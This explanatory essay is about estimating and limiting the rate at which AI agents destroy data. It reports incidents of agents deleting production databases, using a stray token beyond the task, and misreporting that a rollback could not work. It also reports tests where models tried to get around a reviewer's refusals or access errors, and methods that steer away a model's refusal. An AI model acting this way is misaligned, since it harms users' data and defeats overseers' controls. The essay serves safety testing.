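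Published test results can leave the number of independent trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with success defined over 30 attempts at each. Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. Readers can't put these results directly into the formula, and a reported 0 percent without a denominator sets no upper limit on the true rate. The paper took one early example from each developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

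The formula also requires the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not just similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The maker's records contain no such inputs, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal operation. A customer whose data occasionally includes that combination will see failures that nobody could have predicted from the records, even though the two sets of inputs match in every other respect. The folder names ending in "old" are the same kind of gap in the test inputs.

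Some of their other conditions are easy to break with agents, such as the condition that nothing carries over from one trial to the next. If an agent keeps notes between runs, wiping its memory before each test means testing a different system from the one in use. For software that resets periodically, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between two resets as a single input. If an agent keeps its memory for a month, that month of work would count as a single trial.

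Another condition is that the tester notices every failure. Suppose an automatic check catches only 80 percent of harmful deletions because it doesn't cover backups. The 300 clean runs then put an upper limit of 1 percent on the rate of harmful deletions that the check can catch, and about 1.25 percent on the rate of all harmful deletions. The difference is small here, but if the check can't detect a certain kind of deletion at all, no number of runs will reveal it.

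### The limits of testing very reliable software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. The usual requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test systems this reliable. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

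Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working, given that it has worked so far. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, and has seen a system run for a time $t_0$ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for some number of hours without failing has an even chance of lasting as long again. The same rule applies to test runs, so an agent with 300 clean runs has an even chance of getting through the next 300 without a deletion. At 500 runs a day, its chance of getting through the first day is only 38 percent. After 30,000 clean test runs, its chance of getting through a 30-day month at that rate would be 67 percent.

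An observer with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to show that a system's median time to failure is a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins. They looked for other evidence for such a belief, such as the maker's record with earlier products, and found that it supports only modest claims. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 90 percent after eight successes.

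Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequently triggered faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

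Redundancy helps less when systems tend to fail on the same inputs. If two programs each failed on one input in a thousand, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only one in a million. In experiments, separately written programs failed together much more often than that, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Language models also share errors, which limits the benefit of adding a second model.

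These results are less discouraging for agents than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and many agents fit this description. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, while a company's agent might do 500 tasks a day, and the developer can test it in many sandboxes at once. If a run takes ten minutes and the developer has 100 sandboxes, the 30,000 clean runs needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 take 50 hours, which is practical, at least for short tasks. A limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion runs and about 570 years.

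Engineers have drawn different conclusions from these papers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* is more skeptical, noting that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

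Looking back after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct have become more important sources of doubt. They also reject the view that, because the numbers are impossible to prove, engineers can go on approving systems without them. They argue that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, it is better to know that before the system goes into use, which seems right for agents too.

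### Forecasting the most dangerous inputs

A clean run shows that the agent didn't delete anything that time, but not whether the chance of a deletion was one in twenty or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test input by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to that input shows a specified behavior. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more inputs.

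The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For an input with elicitation probability $p$, define a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

which is higher for riskier inputs. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of inputs that score above $\psi$. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of this share follows nearly a straight line among the highest scores:

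$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the level $Q(n)$ that only one input in $n$ exceeds, they set $S=1/n$ and solve:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

(Their paper prints $b$ with the opposite sign in the solution, apparently by mistake.) Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one test input in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in inputs.

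| Number of inputs | Elicitation probability that about one input exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

A thousand ordinary test runs on these inputs would most likely all be clean, but the developer would still have a warning that some future input may carry a 1 or 2 percent risk.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From a test set of 100 to 1,000 of these requests, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which they call worst-query risk. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

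The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so this one tends to overestimate it, which is the safer error.

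Some of the misses were very large, however. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities in this experiment were tiny, so even a large factor meant a small absolute difference, but a factor of 1,000 matters a great deal for an agent that will run millions of times.

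Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad output when each of $n$ inputs gets one sampled answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This extends the earlier formula for repeated samples to inputs with different risks. Forecasts of aggregate risk over up to 500,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they were based on 1,000 test requests.

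In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance of one exact sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make a gas. The model can calculate this in a single pass without writing anything. The probability of a deletion is harder to calculate because an agent can carry one out with many different commands. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts still worked fairly well. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one request would have an elicitation probability above 50 percent. But this method requires at least a million answers, which would take a lot of computation if each one were a complete agent run.

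The experiment closest to agents dealt with what the researchers call misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a system prompt would push the probability of the bad answer above 50 percent. Greedy decoding would choose the bad answer in those same cases, so the forecasts also apply to a model that never samples in use. The average error was about one order of magnitude. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

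These forecasts all assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. They also assume that the trend in the highest test scores continues into the part of the tail that the test didn't reach. The folder agent could violate this second assumption. Its chance of deleting a folder might be practically zero for ordinary names, with no upward trend, and then jump to 1 when a name ends in "old". If one folder in 50,000 has such a name, a test of 1,000 folders will probably not reveal this.

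### Making rare outputs common

To measure an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 directly, a developer needs tens of thousands of samples for a single input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to get by with far fewer, using a technique called importance sampling. The idea is to sample from a modified model that misbehaves more often and then correct for the modification. If the original model writes an answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the modified one writes it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $k$ samples is

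$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model writes a certain delete command with probability 0.0001. In 500 direct samples, the developer would most likely never see it. A modified model writes the same command 20 percent of the time, so about 100 of its 500 samples contain it. Each of these 100 samples gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, and the estimate of the original model's probability is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001.

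The researchers make the modified model by activation steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it writes. They compare these numbers for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it. A model with no tendency to refuse would write answers that the original almost never would, so they keep the modified model's behavior close to the original's. They do this by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, or by letting the modified model write only the first part of an answer. They use a tenth of the requests to find the combination that gives the steadiest estimates.

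Importance sampling was tested on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. It gave about the same results as direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The direct samples also showed that checking only a model's greedy answer can miss harmful behavior. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6 percent of the requests, but over 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

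The accuracy of the estimates is harder to judge for the rarest outputs, because the researchers checked them against only 10,000 direct samples. If 10 of those are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.18 percent. The researchers left requests with no harmful direct samples out of the comparison, so they never checked some of their smallest estimates. They also used another language model to classify answers as harmful, and its mistakes affect the estimates.

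Even an exact estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk from similar ones. The researchers had a model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more persuasive. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Developers therefore need estimates for many inputs, which they can combine using extreme value theory. Using estimates from 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers predicted the highest risks among the other 70 percent quite well.

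Importance sampling can also go wrong without any visible sign, because its estimates are correct only on average over many tests and the developer runs just one. Suppose the original model has two ways to destroy a file, deleting it and overwriting it, each with a probability of 0.00005. The modified model deletes 20 percent of the time but overwrites no more often than before. About 98 percent of tests with 500 samples will contain no overwriting, and the estimate will be about half the true risk. In the remaining tests, a single overwrite will make the estimate roughly 20 times the true risk.

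### Agents with long trajectories

Neither team tested agents that use tools over many steps. The forecasting formula doesn't depend on the length of a run, but it requires measured elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* leaves reasoning models and longer conversations to future work, but gives a formula for them. At each turn, this formula multiplies the running weight by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that turn. Tool and user replies don't affect the weight, because the same reply to the same command is equally likely whichever model wrote the command.

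Small discrepancies accumulate over many tokens. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently by about 0.05 at each token, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 after 100 tokens and about 150 after 10,000, a length that is not unusual for an agent. A few samples can then dominate the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this problem with agents in mind in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. One of their examples is an agent that deletes a production database. They train a modified model to produce the rare event more often, and penalize it for concentrating on only a few of the ways the event can happen. The training doesn't need examples of the event, because it can use a partial signal instead. For example, if the event is an agent obtaining extra permissions and then deleting something, the signal can be the probability of a delete command.

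For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95 percent of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. But these events were things like the presence of particular tokens in a text, and the models were GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, both far less capable than current agents. The team chose small models because checking such rare probabilities takes a very large number of samples.

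Splitting methods sample only from the original model, not a modified one, and break a rare event into less rare stages. If one run in 100 reaches a risky state, and one in 100 continuations from there ends in a deletion, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. A developer can estimate both probabilities with a few thousand runs by saving copies of the risky states and continuing from each many times. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal state to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event, and regularly shifts more of the sampling to them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from physics.

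This method seems well suited to agents because Shah's replay software can already restore a run to an earlier step and sample from there. The developer would need a sandbox that can save and restore everything the agent has changed, and a way to recognize a risky state. Liu and colleagues tested their method on language models' answers to safety-related tasks, so we don't yet know how well it would work with tools.

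The most direct attempt to cover agents that take many steps is theoretical. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyze tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. They apply their analysis to an earlier test of Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. The agent failed all ten attempts at each milestone. If it had instead failed forty attempts at the whole task, the upper limit on its chance of completing the task would be 8.8 percent per trial, at 97.5 percent confidence. With ten failures at each milestone, the upper limit is about 6 in 100,000, because the agent has to pass all four in a row.

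That gain shrinks quickly if the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty tests are enough to bound the overall chance of completing the task below 1 percent for 169 attempts at individual milestones, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent never loses progress, they are enough for only 10 attempts. The lower figure is usually the relevant one for an agent that can save its work and try again.

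The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone is never higher in use than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The tests can't show whether this is true. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and others in which estimates from milestones were lower than agents' actual success rates on complete tasks. One possible reason is that the same cause can lead an agent to pass several milestones. Suppose that destroying a company's backups takes three steps, and the agent takes each of them in 1 percent of tests. If the steps were independent, the agent would take all three in one run in a million. But if the same misreading of the instructions leads to all three, the agent will destroy the backups in one run in a hundred.

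## What should be tested before an agent may delete things?

Whether an agent should have permission to delete things depends partly on what it can reach, how much work it does and whether anyone can recover the data, so a clean test record isn't enough. Several people and companies that lost data to agents in 2025 and 2026 have described situations that a test could have included.

### Five losses

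In July 2025, Replit's app-building agent deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the service. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that the agent deleted it during a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on, and that this "should never be possible".

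The agent therefore had access it didn't need, but nobody has established why it used that access. It wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence, because the model gave that explanation afterward, when asked. The agent also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin reported in a post quoted by LatestLY that the rollback worked.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.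 It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, which hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because they were on the same volume. The newest other backup was three months old.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the command and the stray token, which gave access to everything in the account. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its dashboard, but erased them immediately if they were deleted through its API, the interface for programs. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Railway later recovered the data, according to a post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware.

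Crane also reports that Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which works with a specific set of tools. The chief executive may have meant those tests, but they covered a different agent from the one that deleted the volume.

In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lost files. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on a Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, according to it-daily. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports, and its employee Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said most of the losses happened when users ran Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with full access and no sandbox. He said the model tried to define a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that holds the location of a user's personal files, and then deleted the real home directory by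 mistake. This explanation fits Shumer's loss better than Lemos's.

The other two accounts each rely on one person's Reddit post. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, from August 2026, describes a user who asked for a backup. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where C:\Users appears as /c/Users. It mistook the user's real profile folder for a misplaced backup and tried to remove it.

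In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that an AI coding agent had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, based on a post that has since disappeared. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links to folders elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they linked to. The project's version history was also lost.

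| Loss | Chance | A situation nobody had tested | More access than the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by Masad's account |
| PocketOS database | Unknown | Possibly: a staging task with a powerful token within reach | Yes, by both accounts |
| GPT-5.6 home directories | Probably not chance alone, since the same mistake recurred | Unknown | Probably: full access and no sandbox |
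| Claude Opus 5 profile folder | Unknown | Possibly: two ways of writing the same path | Probably: a backup only has to read the user's files |
| Files behind junctions | Unknown | Possibly: links from test folders to live ones | Probably: the task concerned a test environment |

To find out whether chance played a part, someone would have to restore the starting state and run the agent many times. The explanations from Replit, Railway and OpenAI don't describe such an experiment. They also can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

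Access is the best-documented factor, and a company can change it without knowing why the model acted as it did. Replit started giving apps a separate development database by default, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API. OpenAI steered users toward safer permission modes and added safeguards, as The Decoder reports.

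### How OpenAI tests for destructive actions

OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.6 do something similar. A week before Willison posted the explanation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, described an internal case. A user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a cleanup that may have destroyed unsaved work. A failure can surprise users even when the developer has already seen a similar one.

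One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model overwrites a user's work. The testers plant changes and data in the workspace, and the model has to finish a difficult task without destroying them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for leaving the data alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI relied on extra warnings in the prompt for earlier models, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them.

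OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. If each score is a percentage of independent runs, it would take about 380 runs of each model to distinguish a 5-point gap from chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested its next flagship model for destructive actions in realistic workplace software, including email, browsers and sales software. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions to make mistakes likely, but every task had a safe solution. In some runs, the model also received the confirmation policy that users get by default, which tells it when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often two of the models caused unintended outcomes.

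| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The true rates may be above zero even where the table shows zero. Astra caused no service disruptions without the policy but some with it, and a rule about asking first is unlikely to cause disruptions, so the difference is probably chance. The table doesn't include the number of runs, but a rate that rounds to 0.3 percent requires at least 286 runs. If the zeros for destructive actions come from about that many independent runs, the true rates could be as high as 1 percent.

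Other tests begin just after something has blocked the agent. In Codex, a second model can review risky commands and refuse them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, the software returned a warning or an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The PocketOS agent faced a similar obstacle when its credential didn't match. OpenAI built both tests after training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on them. OpenAI still cautions that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

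All these tests are deliberately difficult, so they can compare models but don't estimate how often ordinary users will lose data. OpenAI gets closer to such an estimate by simulating deployment. It takes recorded work sessions from inside the company, cuts each one off partway and lets the new model continue. Another model imitates the tools' replies, so no real files change, and a monitor grades the new actions from 0 to 4 for severity. Level 3 includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking. On the same set of tasks, Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol.

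The simulation is close to real use but not perfect. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI also warns that its internal use differs from that of its customers. A customer's agent has different tools, instructions and data, so the customer still has to test it.

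### A test procedure

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, contains many of the parts of such a test. Several contributors work at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Together, the draft and the statistical results on clean runs suggest eight steps.

1. List the destructive actions that the agent's tools and credentials make possible, including those the task doesn't need. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, from reading files to moving money and changing access rights. For a folder-tidying agent, the list would include overwriting files and deleting through links. An agent with a command line can do almost anything its credentials allow, so the developer should also search for stored tokens. At PocketOS, such a search might have added "delete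 any volume in the account" to the list.

2. Copy the environment and fill it with replaceable data. The copy should keep awkward features of the original, such as junctions, unusual paths and forgotten tokens. Each token should lead to a dummy service that records the request. If a token still works on the real system, the test itself can cause the loss. A realistic copy also gives the model fewer clues that it is in a test.

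3. Use the model, settings and scaffold that the finished agent will use. Hsu and colleagues assess a deployment, which includes the model version, tools, credentials and environment. They point out that the same product is a different risk with read-only credentials than with credentials for the production system.

4. Vary the situations before repeating any of them. The best source is a random sample of past tasks, because the bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of tasks that the developer tested. Hsu and colleagues also recommend conflicting instructions, failed tools, outdated data, hidden hostile instructions and tasks just outside the agent's remit. The developer should count these separately, since they are more common in the test than in real use. If one of them leads to a deletion, repeating it shows whether the deletion happens every time.

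5. Count attempts as well as losses. If a permission check blocks a delete command, the files survive, but the agent would have deleted them on a system without the check. Hsu and colleagues want developers to report both attempted and blocked actions.

6. Multiply the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out by the number of tasks and the cost of a loss.

7. Widen access in stages. The draft has five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only reads and suggests. In the middle are agents that need a person's approval for every important action, and at the top are agents that act without approval inside limits that software enforces. For an agent that does 50 tasks a week, six weeks at the approval stage produce 300 proposals on real tasks. If a careful reviewer finds no wrong deletion among them, the developer has a bound of 1 percent that doesn't depend on invented test cases.

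8. Retest after any change to the model, the tools, the instructions or the credentials. In the draft's example of a coding agent, the results expire after a month even if nothing changes.

A single safety score would hide information that the sixth step needs. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and define

$$\text{safety}=1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

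An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that does something catastrophic in 1 percent of runs. Someone deciding whether an agent may delete things would want separate counts of minor and catastrophic violations.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company's agent tidies project folders, and 300 varied test runs have produced no destructive action. The true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, an agent doing 50 tasks a week would cause one loss every two weeks on average, and the chance of at least one loss in the first four weeks would be 87 percent.

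Whether this risk is acceptable depends on the costs. In this invented example, the agent saves 20 dollars of work per task, or 52,000 dollars a year. A permanent loss costs 10,000 dollars, so at a rate of 1 percent, the year's 26 losses would cost 260,000 dollars. The company shouldn't grant permission to delete on this evidence alone, even though the real rate may be far below 1 percent.

Safeguards change the calculation. Let $N$ be the number of tasks a year, $p_{\max}$ the highest rate not ruled out, and $a$ the share of wrong deletions that a reviewer stops. Let $u$ be the share of the rest that someone notices and undoes in time, $c$ the cost of a permanent loss and $r$ the cost of restoring the data. Then

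$$\text{yearly cost}\le N\,p_{\max}\,(1-a)\,\big[(1-u)\,c+u\,r\big]$$

The table uses an assumed cost of 200 dollars for restoring data. A nightly backup limits each loss to a day's work, worth 500 dollars, plus the cost of restoring.

| Safeguard | Permanent losses a year, at most | Cost a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | $260,000 |
| Approval by a reviewer who stops 20% of wrong deletions | 20.8 | $208,000 |
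| Approval by a reviewer who stops 80% | 5.2 | $52,000 |
| 48-hour undo, with 90% of deletions noticed in time | 2.6 | $31,000 |
| Credentials that limit any loss to $1,000 | 26 | $26,000 |
| Nightly backup that the agent can't reach | 26, each of a day's work or less | $18,000 |
| Careful approval, undo and limited credentials together | 0.5 | $1,500 |

The last row is optimistic because it treats the safeguards as independent. A reviewer who doesn't recognize an important folder may also be slow to notice that it is missing. The table also leaves out the safeguards' drawbacks, such as the time they take from the reviewer.

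The 48-hour undo also reduces the amount of testing needed. Without safeguards, the agent is worth using only if the company can rule out wrong-deletion rates above 0.2 percent, which takes about 1,500 test runs without a wrong deletion. With the undo, a wrong deletion costs 1,180 dollars on average, so the agent pays for itself at any rate below 1.7 percent, and about 180 such runs are enough. Making deletions reversible will often be cheaper than proving that wrong deletions are rare.

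The company has to test the safeguards too. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume the agent deleted. Someone should delete data in the test environment using the agent's credentials, check that the backup survives, and restore from it. The 90 percent figure in the table also needs checking, since people may take months to notice that an archive has disappeared.

Removing the delete permission from tasks that don't need it is sensible, but it may not lower the highest loss rate that the tests leave possible. Suppose only 10 of the 50 weekly tasks require deleting anything, and the company removes the permission for the other 40. The number of tasks that could cause a loss falls by four fifths, but if the 300 test runs had the same mix, the number of relevant runs also falls by four fifths, to 60. Sixty clean runs leave a possible loss rate of about 5 percent per task, which for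 10 tasks a week is still one loss every two weeks. That bound improves only if the company also runs more tests on the 10 remaining tasks. Limiting what each credential can reach makes every loss smaller, whatever the rate.

Average results are a poor guide when a single loss could put the company out of business. In that case, the company could withhold delete permission from the agent and have a person carry out the few deletions that matter. Hsu and colleagues include this among their controls, as a design in which the agent has no tool for the dangerous action.

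### Objections

Many developers will find this much testing too expensive. If each run costs one dollar, 300 runs cost less than a single loss in the example, although building a realistic copy of the environment may cost much more. Cost is a bigger obstacle when the acceptable rate of loss is very low. To allow no more than one loss in ten years, the company would have to rule out rates above 1 in 26,000, which takes 78,000 clean runs, repeated after each important change. For most companies, undo and narrow credentials are the only affordable way to get that kind of protection.

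People delete the wrong things too, and companies still give them access. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and permissions, and a company could estimate the human error rate from its records of restored files. Agents might well do better. But there are two reasons to be stricter with agents even if they make mistakes at the same rate. They act so fast that nobody can step in, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Their mistakes can also recur wherever people use the same model, as the GPT-5.6 reports suggest, while one employee's confusion usually affects one company. Abdelwahab adds that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

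Reviewers can start approving actions out of habit. Even at the highest rate in the example, 99 of every 100 runs are harmless, so a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right. Hsu and colleagues cite automation research in which people supervising a competent system become slow and inattentive. They suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest planting wrong proposals, which the software blocks if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers nearly always approve without looking, the draft classifies the agent as one that works without approval of each action, whatever its settings.

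The zero-failure bound also applies to reviewers. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted mistakes may still miss up to 14 percent of similar ones, which is enough to justify the careful reviewer in the table. But the planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, and the reviewer needs to see exactly which files or database the command will affect.

Approval also fails if the agent can skip it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 on OpenAI's general test of whether a model asks for confirmation during computer use, so it did not always handle confirmation correctly. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the API. For example, a server could hold every deletion until someone types the volume's name on a device the agent can't use.

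Some developers may prefer to wait for the next model because newer models tend to break rules less often. Astra's results support this, but GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's simulation, which OpenAI attributes partly to greater persistence. Companies also give better models more work. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per task but gets three times as many tasks, losses rise by half.

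### Minimum reliability levels

Hsu and colleagues want financial institutions to publish a profile of each agent. The profile would state what the agent may and may not do, how independently it works, in which setting, and which controls contain it. It would also include pass-or-fail conditions, which they call floors in the draft. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however well it does its tasks on average. For a coding agent, the example floors include never attempting a catastrophic action, recovering from every tool failure, and recognizing often enough when a task is outside its scope.

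Readers could judge the strength of a profile's evidence by its level. At the first level, an institution only describes its agent from documents and settings. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, a qualified outsider runs the tests. If the evidence reaches the third level for permitted actions but only the first for controls, the profile counts as first-level. This seems right for permission to take destructive actions, because one untested control can be enough to cause a loss.

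According to the draft, US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk. Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners published a framework in July 2026 for checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. These checks can block forbidden actions, but they can't detect whether a permitted deletion is a mistake.

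The main weakness of the proposed floors is that they don't specify how much testing is enough. An agent can meet the condition of no attempted catastrophic action in 30 runs or in 3,000, but the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 9.5 percent after 30 clean runs, compared with 0.1 percent after 3,000. The draft lists the number of repetitions among its open questions. A floor for the folder agent could require no attempted deletion outside the assigned folder in 1,500 runs on different real tasks, and a successful restore from a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach.
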